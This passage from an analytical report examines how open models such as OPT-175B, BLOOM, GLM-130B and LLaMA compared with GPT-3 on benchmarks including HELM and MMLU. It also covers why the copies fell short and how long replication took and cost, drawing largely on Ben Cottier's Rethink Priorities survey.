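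BLOOM was stronger in languages other than English. BigScience measured its translations with BLEU, which rates overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. From Swahili into English, BLOOM scored 37.4, compared with 30.4 for a small model built for translation. From Yoruba, which had very little text in the training data, it scored only 4.1. BLOOM also wrote better summaries than OPT in a range of languages. It solved 15.5% of programming problems at the first attempt, about the same as the much smaller NeoX.

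### Stanford's HELM

Each developer chose its own tests, which makes their results hard to combine. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), usually known as HELM, found that published results covered only 17.9% of its 16 core tasks for the average model. The Stanford team then ran 30 models under the same conditions, which raised the share to 96%.

The tasks included answering questions, summarising news, ranking search results and detecting toxic comments. Prompts normally contained five examples, which were the same for every question in a task. The team repeated each run with three different sets of examples. Besides accuracy, it measured qualities such as toxicity and resistance to typing errors. The evaluation cost $38,001 in API fees, and running the open models took about 19,500 GPU-hours.

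HELM ranks the models by win rate. It compares each model's score on each task with every other model's, and the win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model scores better, regardless of the margin.

Text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, was the most accurate model, with a win rate above 90%. OPT-175B was the best of the open models and ranked above the original davinci. BLOOM was roughly level with davinci, near the bottom of the ten most accurate models. NeoX was not among those ten, all of which had at least 50 billion parameters.

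By this measure Meta had matched GPT-3, but the ranking slightly overstates how well OPT did. On most tasks, the best open model came within five points of the best closed one. The exceptions were search and the tasks that depend most on knowledge, including MMLU and trivia questions answered from memory. OPT also scored 50.1% at detecting toxic comments, no better than chance, which is odd given Meta's finding that it beat davinci at recognising hate speech. Davinci's position is uncertain too. On one reading task it scored 38, 61 or 64 out of 100, depending on which five examples the prompt contained.

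Liang and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted ordinary text. OPT-175B, BLOOM and NeoX were among the best of the 30 models, ahead of some that easily beat them on the tasks. One of the three text collections was the Pile, which gave an advantage to models trained on it, but the open models also did well on the other two. Across model families, how well a model predicted text was a poor guide to its accuracy on the tasks. This is a reason for caution about using loss formulas to estimate the least compute needed to match GPT-3.

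### Scores on MMLU

MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, shows the gap in knowledge most clearly. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. All scores below come from prompts with five examples.

| Model | All 57 subjects, from Meta's LLaMA paper | Five subjects, from HELM's results website |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 43.9% | 42.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 33.6% | 27.6% |
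| OPT-175B | not listed | 31.8% |
| BLOOM | not listed | 29.9% |
| LLaMA-13B | 46.9% | 42.2% |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.4% | 58.4% |

HELM's five subjects contain only about 500 questions, so each score has a margin of error of roughly four points either way. That is too wide to tell whether OPT-175B was better than BLOOM. But OPT scored 7 points above random guessing and GPT-3 scored 17 points above it, a difference too large for the margin of error to explain.

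LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 by three points on the full test and tied with it on the five subjects HELM used, so it is safer to call the two models equal. LLaMA-65B scored far higher than GPT-3 on both.

### How the method changes the score

A tester can put a multiple-choice question to a language model in two main ways. One is to print the question with its four options, labelled A to D, and see which letter the model considers most probable. The other is to leave the options out, add each answer to the question in turn, and see which full text the model considers most probable. Some answers are common phrases that would be probable after almost any question, so testers often correct for this:

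score of an answer = probability after the question ÷ probability on its own

When EleutherAI scored the text of MMLU answers instead of their letters, accuracy rose by about as much as it did when a model grew from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. After an anatomy question, a base model may give a high probability to the answer "Branch of the thyrocervical trunk" but not to C, the letter that labels it.

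Liang and colleagues found the same with other tests. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, OPT-175B scored 79.1% when they scored each continuation separately and 30.2% when they listed the options with letters. The first score would place it among the best models in the study, while the second is close to what guessing would score.

No single evaluation method is fair to every model. The table shows results on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, for OPT-175B and a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model tuned with human feedback.

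| Method | OPT-175B | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scored separately, with correction | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| Answers scored separately | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Options listed with letters | 30.9% | 69.6% |

OPT was slightly ahead or almost 40 points behind, depending on the method. With each model's best method, the gap was 11 points.

HELM's standard MMLU test has models choose among lettered options, which probably makes OPT and BLOOM look less knowledgeable than they were. The same may be true of davinci, but the Stanford team left commercial models out of its comparison of answer formats to save money. GPT-3's lead on MMLU could therefore come partly from skill at handling lettered options. It probably also reflects greater knowledge, since the open models trailed on trivia questions without options too, although the models that scored highest on those questions were newer than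 GPT-3.

Hugging Face had a similar problem in 2023 with its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that used EleutherAI's testing software. LLaMA-65B scored 48.8% on MMLU there, compared with the 63.4% Meta had published, and ranked below Falcon, a newer open model. Analytics India Magazine reported that Yao Fu, a researcher, reran the test without special prompts and found LLaMA ahead. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to scoring. The leaderboard compared the probabilities of whole answers, while the original test compared only those of the answer letters. A user's post, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, attributed the low score to the way an old version of the software split text into tokens, and predicted that a newer version would give 63.7%.

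In this case, scoring the whole answer lowered the result, the opposite of what EleutherAI had seen. NeoX still followed the earlier pattern, scoring about 33% with whole answers and 26% with letters. Perhaps only fairly capable models can use lettered options, and those models score best with them. NeoX's 33.6% in Meta's table is close to its whole-answer score. If Meta scored NeoX on whole answers, the table in effect compares NeoX and GPT-3 on two different tests.

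Scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. With one change to the prompt for a reading task, Anthropic's model scored 67.3%, but BLOOM's score fell from around 60% to 8.5%. Developers can choose a method that makes their own model look better. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives the example of Google, which compared Gemini Ultra's MMLU score using an elaborate prompting technique with GPT-4's score using five plain examples in the prompt.

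Leaked test questions also complicate comparisons, especially between GPT-3 and much later models. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that newer models reached the human baseline on MMLU and HellaSwag, and that some showed signs of having been trained on test material. Hugging Face then switched to harder tests.

### Why OPT and BLOOM fell short

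In *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023), Jingfeng Yang counts a model as a failure if it is at least about as large as GPT-3 but does not match the scores in OpenAI's original paper. By that definition, Yang judged both OPT-175B and BLOOM to be failures. Ben Cottier first accepted OPT-175B as a replication but later changed his verdict too. "Failed" is too harsh a word for OPT given its overall HELM ranking, but it did fall short of GPT-3 on MMLU, and that gap needs explaining.

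Too little training is the easiest explanation to rule out, because OPT was trained on as many tokens as GPT-3, and BLOOM was trained on more. All three models were undertrained by DeepMind's later standard.

Yang points out that the open models had smaller collections of text to train on. OpenAI took GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens from a collection of about 500 billion, while Meta had only 180 billion and had to repeat much of its text. Repetition at this level probably did little harm. When NeoX began its second pass through the Pile, Black and colleagues did not see its predictions get worse on text it had not trained on.

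The contents of the data are a better explanation. OpenAI trained a classifier to select better web pages, and Yang argues that neither Meta nor BigScience did anything equivalent. Yang also blames duplicates in the Pile for some of OPT's weakness. This second claim is less convincing because Meta removed duplicates from all its data, although its advice to later users of the Pile suggests it thought more cleaning was worthwhile.

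Meta's choice of sources may have mattered more than either. It left out the Pile's biomedical articles, scientific preprints and court opinions, which contain much of the kind of knowledge MMLU tests. This would explain why OPT kept up with GPT-3 on common-sense benchmarks but fell behind on exams. NeoX trained on all of those sources and still did poorly, but it was so much smaller than OPT that its scores don't rule out this explanation.

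Yang criticises the corpus BigScience used to train BLOOM for having too much data from academic datasets and too little varied web text. More than a third of the corpus did come from Common Crawl, but that part was spread over many languages.

Training instability is a possible cause only for OPT. Yang suspects that Meta's repeated changes during training harmed the model. This is plausible, but nobody has trained a second OPT-175B to check. BLOOM had a fairly smooth final training run and still scored lower in HELM. The extra normalisation step that BigScience added for stability may have hurt BLOOM on prompts without examples, but it is less likely to explain the HELM results because those prompts contained examples.

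BLOOM had a handicap of its own, because only 30% of its training text was in English. That is about 110 billion tokens, compared with nearly 300 billion for OPT. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose that BLOOM learned nothing useful for English from its other languages. Its predicted loss on English would then be

1.82 + 0.06 + 0.19 = 2.07,

compared with 2.01 for GPT-3. A model with about 24 billion parameters would reach the same loss after reading 300 billion tokens of English. In the worst case, then, the other languages made BLOOM as weak in English as a model a seventh of its size.

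The true loss from training on other languages was almost certainly smaller, because text in different languages shares facts and patterns of reasoning, and BLOOM did about as well as OPT on English comprehension when the prompt included an example. The other languages probably explain part of BLOOM's shortfall, but not OPT's, since Meta's data was mostly English. Of these explanations, only differences in the training data could apply to both models. That explanation remains a guess without a controlled comparison, which would require data that OpenAI never released.

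LLaMA-13B matched GPT-3 with far fewer parameters, which supports the view that the copies didn't fall short because they had too few. But Meta also trained LLaMA-13B on more than three times as many tokens, so its results don't show how much OPT would have gained from better data alone.

### The GPT-3 that people were using

By the time Meta and BigScience released their models, OpenAI's customers were using newer models than the GPT-3 of 2020. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, the default on its API. It had trained the model with human feedback, as Meta later did with Llama 2-Chat. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a successor designed for conversation, in November 2022.

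OPT-175B seemed clumsy next to these products. *OPT* notes that, when given an instruction, the model tended to write a dialogue beginning with that instruction instead of carrying it out. It also got stuck repeating itself. The original GPT-3 was also a base model and needed similarly careful prompts, but by 2022 fewer people remembered using it.

An open model that matched the GPT-3 of 2020 would still have looked far worse than text-davinci-002, the version OpenAI was selling when HELM tested 30 models. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, text-davinci-002 scored 62.0% and the next-best model scored about 36%. On school mathematics problems, text-davinci-002 scored 35.0%. OpenAI's programming model, code-davinci-002, did better, but no other model scored above 16%.

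Liang and colleagues credit instruction tuning with much of this lead. Their other main evidence is Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, which came close to a Microsoft and Nvidia model ten times its size. However, OpenAI had disclosed very little about how it built text-davinci-002, and Yang notes that the later GPT-3 models had also trained on code. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of instruction tuning with that of a different base model.

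Meta and BigScience made instruction-tuned versions of their models, called OPT-IML and BLOOMZ. BLOOMZ was much better than BLOOM at new tasks described without examples, but slightly worse at programming. Yang considered both OPT-IML and BLOOMZ still far behind InstructGPT, which suggests that the base models were also weaker, or that OpenAI's training on human feedback helped more than training on the public datasets Meta and BigScience used.

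Yang's essay is an example of the shifting comparison. It defines failure by the scores in the 2020 paper but explains that "GPT-3" in the text mostly means the instruction-tuned versions, so a reader could easily conclude that the copies were further from the original than they were. The open models clearly did not equal what a customer could rent in 2022, but that is a question about competition, whereas replication depends on whether they equalled the system OpenAI described in 2020.

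### Flan-T5 and the definition of a match

In October 2022 Google released Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone could download and use commercially. Meta's LLaMA paper gives an MMLU score of 55.1% for Flan-T5-XXL, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3.

Unlike GPT-3, Flan-T5 has an encoder, which reads the whole request first, so its representation of each word can draw on the words after it as well as those before. A decoder then writes the answer one token at a time. Google built the model by fine-tuning T5-11B, which had been trained mainly to fill in gaps in text, on more than 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions.

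Flan-T5-XXL does not replicate GPT-3 under Cottier's strict definition because its architecture is different. It also fails the compute test, since T5-11B took about a tenth of GPT-3's training compute and fine-tuning added little more. It does count as a replication if the standard is performance on MMLU.

However, MMLU makes models like Flan-T5 look stronger than they are. Flan-T5 was trained on many question-answering datasets, including some in MMLU's multiple-choice format, though not on MMLU itself. GPT-3 had to learn the format from five examples. HELM did not test Flan-T5, but it did test T0++, another 11-billion-parameter model built from T5 and tuned on many tasks. T0++ beat OPT-175B on MMLU by about nine points, but of the two, only OPT-175B ranked in the top ten overall.

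For classification and similar tasks with clear answers, Yang recommended fine-tuning Flan-T5 before trying GPT-3, but preferred GPT-3 for writing, programming and work that required a wide range of abilities. A company that wanted to sort customer complaints could therefore have used Flan-T5 as an open substitute for GPT-3 from October 2022. Anyone who wanted an open general-purpose text generator still had to use OPT or BLOOM, which had weaker knowledge, or wait for LLaMA in February 2023.

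## How long replication took and what it cost

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI described it, but BLOOM, the first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download, came out only after about 26 months. No model that clearly matched GPT-3's benchmark scores was available to everyone until LLaMA leaked, after about 33 months. By 2022, replicating GPT-3 cost a few million dollars in computing, several times less than OpenAI had probably spent on the original.

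The cost figures and much of the early timeline come from a survey that Ben Cottier published in December 2022 through the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He spent about 500 hours on it and consulted about 30 people, 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

### How Cottier found the models

In *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier describes searching a public database of machine-learning systems for language models that met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which included a threshold of 10²³ FLOP. He also asked Connor Leahy of EleutherAI about attempts to copy GPT-3 and checked a list of recent Chinese models. By September 2022 he had found 13 GPT-3-like models, including GPT-3 itself.

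He studied nine models in detail. Two of them, GPT-NeoX-20B and the Chinese model PanGu-α, were trained with too little compute to count as GPT-3-like, but he included them as failed attempts to build such a model.

On the opening sheet of the public database behind the survey, Cottier warns that his data are incomplete and do not always come from the most reliable sources. Many of his cost estimates span a factor of ten. He gives most of them a 90% interval, meaning a range he thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. These intervals are less objective than they look because they often rest on his own judgement.

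### Dates for different users and standards

The table dates each of the four events that people call "replication". The middle column includes any model trained with about as much compute as GPT-3. The right-hand column includes only models that roughly matched or beat GPT-3 on benchmarks. The months are counted from GPT-3's publication in May 2020.

| Event | Comparable training compute | Comparable benchmark scores |
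|---|---|---|
| Another developer has the model | Gopher, December 2020 (7 months) | Gopher, December 2020 (7 months) |
| Approved researchers can get the weights | OPT-175B, May 2022 (23 months) | GLM-130B, August 2022 (about 26 months) |
| Anyone can download the weights | BLOOM, July 2022 (about 26 months) | LLaMA leak, March 2023 (about 33 months) |
| Businesses can use the weights | BLOOM, July 2022 (about 26 months) | Llama 2, July 2023 (about 38 months) |

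The standard does not change the first date but makes the last date a year later. The release of Llama 2 is the latest reasonable date for commercial use, because other developers had begun releasing open copies of LLaMA a little earlier. For tasks like those in MMLU, businesses could already use Flan-T5 29 months after GPT-3.

The seven months for Gopher understate OpenAI's lead. Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, in which case DeepMind was about 14 months behind. He thinks OpenAI could have published four months sooner than it did. An OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held the paper back, partly because of concerns about speeding up progress towards general AI. Cottier thinks DeepMind could have announced Gopher nine months earlier than it did.

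### Closed models that came sooner

Nine GPT-3-like models appeared between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, but their developers did not release any of their weights. The table lists seven of these models, with Cottier's estimates of when each finished training and how good it was.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Finished | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2020 | better |
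| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion | about May 2021 | perhaps as good |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | about June 2021 | similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | about July 2021 | better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | 245 billion | about July 2021 | probably similar, in Chinese |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | 260 billion | about September 2021 | probably similar, in Chinese |
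| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | about November 2021 | better |

The other two were DeepMind's Chinchilla and LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter Google model that was probably worse than GPT-3.

Some of these judgements rest on very little. For the largest HyperCLOVA model, Cottier found almost nothing beyond a press release. One database puts its training compute at 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, but the usual formula gives more than ten times as much:

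6 × 204 billion × 560 billion ≈ 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Cottier settled on about 5 × 10²³ and gave the model an even chance of being at least as powerful as GPT-3.

Jurassic-1-Jumbo is better evidence of how widely the ability to train such models had spread. AI21 Labs, a start-up, trained it about a year after GPT-3's publication. The company had raised about $34.5 million, so training the model was a large investment. It sold access through an API, as OpenAI had done, so researchers could query the model but not examine it.

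A large parameter count did not guarantee a good model. PanGu-α, from Huawei, Peking University and two partners, had more parameters than GPT-3 and may have finished training as early as October 2020. But its largest version was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion, and used about a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Cottier is 90% confident that it was clearly worse than GPT-3.

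### GLM-130B and its application form

Tsinghua University's GLM-130B, which handles both English and Chinese, was the first model to combine scores at GPT-3's level with some outside access to the weights. Its developers reported that it beat GPT-3 by about one point on MMLU, four points on LAMBADA and nine points on a selection of tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. The one-point lead on MMLU shows little by itself. Cottier suspects the developers chose tests on which the model did well, but he still thinks it was probably better than GPT-3, a judgment based on only about two hours' work.

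It is unclear how open GLM-130B was at first. Its developers announced on 4 August 2022 that the weights were publicly available, but when Cottier looked on 13 October, he found an application form much like the one for OPT-175B. The table therefore lists it as gated. Readers who doubt the scores its developers reported can instead use LLaMA's official release to approved researchers in February 2023, which makes the replication time 33 months.

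### Cottier's change of mind about OPT-175B

The best-known estimate of how long replication took is Cottier's 23 months, which counts OPT-175B as the first successful copy of GPT-3. On the 14 benchmarks he could compare, OPT-175B scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average, just within his limit for a successful copy.

Readers objected that people who had used OPT-175B found it much worse than GPT-3. One reader thought the complaint might be unfair, since the GPT-3 people were using in 2022 was much better than the one in the 2020 paper. Cottier replied that this probably didn't matter much, because Meta had taken most of its comparison scores from the 2020 paper. His reply supports Meta's benchmark comparison, but it doesn't show that users were also comparing OPT-175B with the older GPT-3.

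Cottier nevertheless accepted the main objection, and wrote that if he were starting again he "probably would not have classed OPT-175B as a successful replication". In January 2023 he added a note to the survey saying that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely to be significantly worse than GPT-3 overall, but he had no time to revise the rest.

Without OPT-175B, no model in the survey meets his strict definition, which requires the same architecture and nearly equal scores, so the 23-month figure no longer holds. The only other serious attempt he knew of was EleutherAI's. LLaMA does not qualify either, because Meta changed the architecture. By then hardly anyone had a reason to train an exact copy, since newer designs gave better results for less money.

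Cottier used OPT-175B to estimate the cost of replicating GPT-3, so his figures are for a model somewhat worse than GPT-3.

### What the training runs cost

Rethink Priorities gives these estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets. The project lengths come from a later part of the same survey.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
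| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project length | 92 days | 78 days |

The core team includes the people who built the model and ran the main benchmarks, but not those who only tested it for bias or wrote about its effects on society.

To estimate the total, Cottier assumed that a project uses about three times as much compute as its final run, with a range of two to five. He combined ranges instead of single numbers, and the most expensive possibilities probably pull his average above $36 million (three times $12 million). A researcher at an AI company had told him that preliminary work takes at least half of the total, and perhaps far more for a team that is learning as it goes. The totals for NeoX, OPT-175B and BLOOM were 1.5 to 2.7 times the final run, which suggests that three is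 slightly high.

### Why the price fell

Cottier estimated that the final training run for OPT-175B cost a seventh as much as GPT-3's, and attributed the fall mainly to better chips. OpenAI used V100s and Meta used A100s. Google's cloud service rented out both chips at similar prices, but an A100 can do up to 312 trillion operations per second, compared with 125 trillion for a V100, so a dollar bought about 2.5 times as much arithmetic on an A100.

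He considered the A100 up to six times as efficient, because it also has more than twice the memory, so a model fits on fewer chips. This probably overstates the advantage, because using more chips costs extra only if they spend more time waiting for one another. Otherwise, they finish sooner.

That waiting lowers utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that the training program achieves. When a reader asked about the fall in cost, Cottier wrote that he should have mentioned utilisation, which was reportedly 21% for GPT-3 and 47% for OPT-175B. The two improvements together give

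(312 / 125) × (47 / 21) ≈ 5.6,

which accounts for most of the sevenfold fall.

However, the 47% figure reflects Meta's best speed, and it probably counts operations that the GPUs repeated to save memory. Cottier noted that he could not tell whether developers were reporting an average, a maximum or a single measurement. At 47% utilisation and Google's full rental price, OPT-175B's final run would have cost $1.74 million, almost exactly his estimate. That amount would cover about 25 days of uninterrupted training, but the run took 56 to 63 days.

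Renting 992 GPUs for the whole period would take 1.3–1.5 million GPU-hours and cost $3.9–4.4 million at Google's price of $2.93 an hour, or $2.5–2.8 million with the discount for a one-year commitment. Meta's actual price is unknown, but the final run probably cost more than Cottier's estimate of $1.7 million. The cost would then have fallen three- to fivefold from his $12 million estimate for GPT-3, or further if OpenAI also lost a lot of time to breakdowns. The $6 million total for OPT-175B is a safer figure because it includes an allowance for failed runs.

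### How skill trades against money

A skilled team needs less money to train the same model. Cottier expressed this with a simple formula:

B = K × Q × D × C / U

- B is the total budget for compute.
- K is total compute divided by the compute of the final run. A team that needs few experiments has a low K.
- Q is the arithmetic in the final run. For GPT-3 it is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3.14 × 10⁸ petaflop.
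- D is the fraction of the full rental price that the team pays. Cottier assumed 0.63 for a one-year commitment on Google's cloud and 0.3 for a team that owns its hardware.
- C is the full rental price of one petaflop on a chip running at maximum speed, about $0.0026 for an A100.
- U is utilisation.

For a model with GPT-3's training compute, Q × C is about $816,000. This is what a single perfect run would cost at full price, with every chip at maximum speed. The other three variables raise or lower that cost. Cottier worked out what a team would have to achieve on budgets of $1 million, $3 million and $10 million.

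| | $1 million | $3 million | $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| K (total ÷ final run) | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| D (fraction of full price) | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| U (utilisation) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Cost by the formula | $0.98 million | $2.9 million | $8.6 million |
| Who could manage it | a leading laboratory with its own hardware | a start-up with $10 million and four experienced engineers | four people with two years' experience between them |

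In Cottier's model, the least experienced team pays nearly nine times as much as the leading laboratory for the same final run. It spends 2.5 times as much on experiments relative to that run, pays 2.1 times as much for each hour and gets 1.7 times less out of each chip. The hourly price has little to do with skill. Cottier included it because the best engineers tend to work for companies that own data centres, so "talent" in his model partly reflects the employer's wealth.

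EleutherAI did better than he assumed for inexperienced teams. Its K was about 1.5 and its utilisation about 0.375. At those rates and with a one-year rental discount, a GPT-3-sized run would have cost

$816,000 × 1.5 × 0.63 / 0.375 ≈ $2.1 million.

That is probably too hopeful. Stella Biderman told Cottier that the group had already trained several smaller models and "probably got a bit lucky". A model nine times larger would also have needed many more GPUs, and it is harder to keep that many running together.

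Cottier concluded that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 for about $2 million (interval $0.5–5 million). For about $10 million ($3–30 million), four people with modest experience could have done it. These ranges overlap, and he was only 70% confident that his estimation model was broadly right. It leaves out how long a project may take and the difficulty of setting up an organisation to run it. The estimated effect of skill on cost is still plausible, but the exact dollar amounts are illustrative.

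Almost no academic group could raise $10 million. Cottier estimated a 10% chance that a Western government agency would give an academic group that much for a language model within five years. BigScience, his main example of a publicly funded project, received compute worth about $3 million from French agencies.

DeepMind's results on compute-optimal training made cheaper replication possible. Cottier estimated that a team using this method could match GPT-3's predicted loss with a final run costing $0.29 million on its own hardware or $0.96 million on rented machines. The later correction to DeepMind's formula nearly doubles both figures.

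### The price of running a copy

Running a finished model cost far less than training one. Rethink Priorities estimates that one copy of BLOOM could generate 150 million English words a day for $240 of rented computing. The same amount of text from OpenAI's API cost about $4,000. Using the API took almost no technical skill, while setting up BLOOM would have taken a very good computer science graduate about three months.

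Cottier also estimated the cost of producing text for a large disinformation campaign. Text equal to 1% of all tweets for a year would have cost about $160,000 in computing ($88,000–260,000) and $250,000 for ten software and machine-learning engineers. He took this as a reason to focus on who could train models, since the cost of using them would stop far fewer people. In February 2023, however, he added a note that he had changed his view on how the costs of using and developing models compare. His estimate also didn't cover whether anyone would believe the text.

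### What slowed replication and what sped it up

Cottier considered access to compute the biggest obstacle to building GPT-3-like models, followed by expertise. He estimated that compute for an average project cost 16 times as much as salaries, with a wide interval of 3 to 81. The ratio for OPT-175B was similar. Eleven people on $150,000 a year would earn about $350,000 in 78 days, compared with $6 million for compute. Cottier put the cost of producing GPT-3's unprocessed training text at $660,000 ($270,000 to $1.3 million).

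Expertise was scarcer than salary figures indicate. Good engineers may refuse to move for a ten-week project, and hiring ten of them for one or two years would cost $1.5–3 million. Researchers told Cottier that universities had particular trouble, because keeping a training run going on hundreds of machines does little for a PhD student's career. Every team that succeeded had at least ten people, with the possible exception of BLOOM, where an engineer on the project thought the engineering group had "probably three".

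EleutherAI's case shows how hard it is to tell whether a team lacked skill or only GPUs. Sid Black, who did most of the work on NeoX, estimated a 40–50% chance that the team had the skill for a full GPT-3 and lacked only the GPUs. Cottier was 65% confident of roughly the same thing in one part of his survey, but in another he called it only "more than 20% likely".

He ranked three things that made replication faster or more likely: publicity about GPT-3, free compute from sponsors and free software for training large models.

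GPT-3 seems to have become famous more through its API than through the paper, which OpenAI wrote in a dull style to avoid hype. Google searches for the model stayed at 1–2% of their later peak for six weeks after publication. They rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when people with access to the API posted examples on Twitter of GPT-3 writing working software.

Cottier's best guess is that knowledge of GPT-3 brought forward similar work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18. He started from an estimate that GPT-3 had arrived 11 months earlier than experts expected, which he got by combining three figures. The average trend in training compute pointed to a date 25 months later than the real one. Allowing for the fact that some models are always well above the trend reduced this to 2 months, and a researcher's remark suggested 12. He gave these figures weights of 30%,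 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months.

Other reasonable weights would give estimates from a few months to nearly two years. Publicity clearly mattered, but this is weak evidence that it mattered most.

By September 2022, outsiders could get the weights of only three GPT-3-like models. Two of them, BLOOM and GLM-130B, used compute that sponsors had paid for. GLM-130B's sponsor was the start-up Zhipu.AI.

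Black told Cottier that the free software packages Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed were frustrating and slow to adapt, but that Megatron-LM was "really fast" and he was glad to have both.

Cottier, writing for Rethink Priorities, estimated that the lack of published training code from OpenAI delayed EleutherAI by about two months (one to six months) and Meta's OPT-175B by about two weeks (one to six weeks). Meta lost less time because it had more engineers and more experience. Cottier based the EleutherAI estimate on the year or more that the group spent writing its code, and the OPT-175B estimate on Meta's 11-week logbook. He was 90% confident that code released long after a model would speed up the leading laboratories by no more than a month, since they already had their own.

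The GPT-3 paper's list of training settings also saved replicators some trial and error. Cottier estimates that this saved the OPT-175B project about $440,000, with an interval of $68,000 to $1.6 million. He gives two estimates of the time it saved the NeoX project, two weeks in one part of the survey and a month in another.

All of this is small compared with the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B. OpenAI made replication more tedious by withholding its code, but that cannot have caused most of the wait.

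### Was compute really the main barrier?

A shortage of compute explains why universities and volunteers did not build GPT-3-like models, but companies that had built one kept the weights private for other reasons. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told Cottier that the company had withheld Gopher's weights to limit the spread of systems that could cause harm without further safety work. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said ethical concerns were the most important reason at Google. AI21 Labs had an obvious commercial reason, since it was selling access to its model. If any of these companies had released its weights, the public could have had a model like GPT-3 in 2021.

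Meta's timetable also suggests that compute was not the whole problem. The OPT project took 78 days from its start to the end of training in January 2022, so it must have begun around October 2021, about 17 months after GPT-3. Meta published OPT-175B about four months after training ended, 23 months after GPT-3. Meta could easily have afforded a few million dollars in 2020. It may have been waiting for A100s or better software, or it may have had little interest in copying GPT-3 until late 2021.

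Google is the clearest case of a company that was able to replicate GPT-3 but not very interested in doing so. It had more computing power than almost anyone, yet Cottier estimates that Google took 18 months to surpass GPT-3, while DeepMind took seven. Turc told him that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" even before OpenAI, but that she did not know whether such a model would have been a priority. DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 came out, and Irving recalled that GPT-3 gave the work "an organizational push".

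Cottier largely accepts this point. He says that Google and DeepMind lacked only the insight that very large language models were so useful, and that the attention a result gets matters as much as its publication. So his ranking is best read as applying to everyone else. The cost of compute kept out groups without a rich backer, while interest and release policy decided what the big companies did.

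His definition also makes compute look more important than it was. A model had to use at least 10²³ FLOP to count as GPT-3-like. That much compute costs about $650,000 at Google's full price and 40% utilisation, before any experiments. The threshold nearly guarantees that everyone on the list had a lot of money, and it excludes cheaper models that matched GPT-3, such as LLaMA-13B. The survey also cannot include organisations that considered such a project and decided against it.

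All of this evidence concerns copies of a single model. When a reader asked how much the conclusions depended on choosing GPT-3, Cottier answered that if his cases did not generalise at all, his probabilities for broader claims would shift by about 20 percentage points on average. That is a large change for predictions he had made with 65% or 70% confidence.

Cottier's replies about other models fit the view that compute matters, but they also show that release decisions matter. He thought GPT-2 had been easier to copy partly because it took about a hundredth of GPT-3's compute, and partly because OpenAI had released smaller versions of it. He estimated that the image generator Stable Diffusion had been about 36 times cheaper to train than GPT-3. He got that figure by multiplying a sixfold difference in compute by the sixfold advantage he had estimated for the A100, so the true ratio is probably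 lower.

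## The 2023 fine-tuning wave and what it added

Within five weeks of Meta's announcement of LLaMA, a programmer had got the smaller models running on a laptop, and two academic teams had turned them into chatbots for $600 or less each. Raters often judged such chatbots' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's, but the chatbots compared less well with ChatGPT on tests with checkable answers. Fine-tuning had trained the models to respond helpfully, but most of their knowledge came from Meta's original training run.

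### The first three months

The table counts days from the announcement of LLaMA. For GPT4All and Dolly it gives the latest possible date.

| Day | Date in 2023 | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 February | LLaMA, for approved researchers |
| 7 | 3 March | The leaked weights |
| 14 | 10 March | llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on a laptop |
| 17 | 13 March | Alpaca, a chatbot from Stanford |
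| 34 | 30 March | Vicuna, a chatbot from the academic group LMSYS |
| about 34 | around the end of March | Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley |
| by 96 | by the end of May | GPT4All, a chatbot trained on ChatGPT's answers |
| 66 to 96 | May | QLoRA, a cheaper fine-tuning method, and its chatbot Guanaco |
| by 118 | by 22 June | The second version of Dolly, a chatbot that businesses could use |

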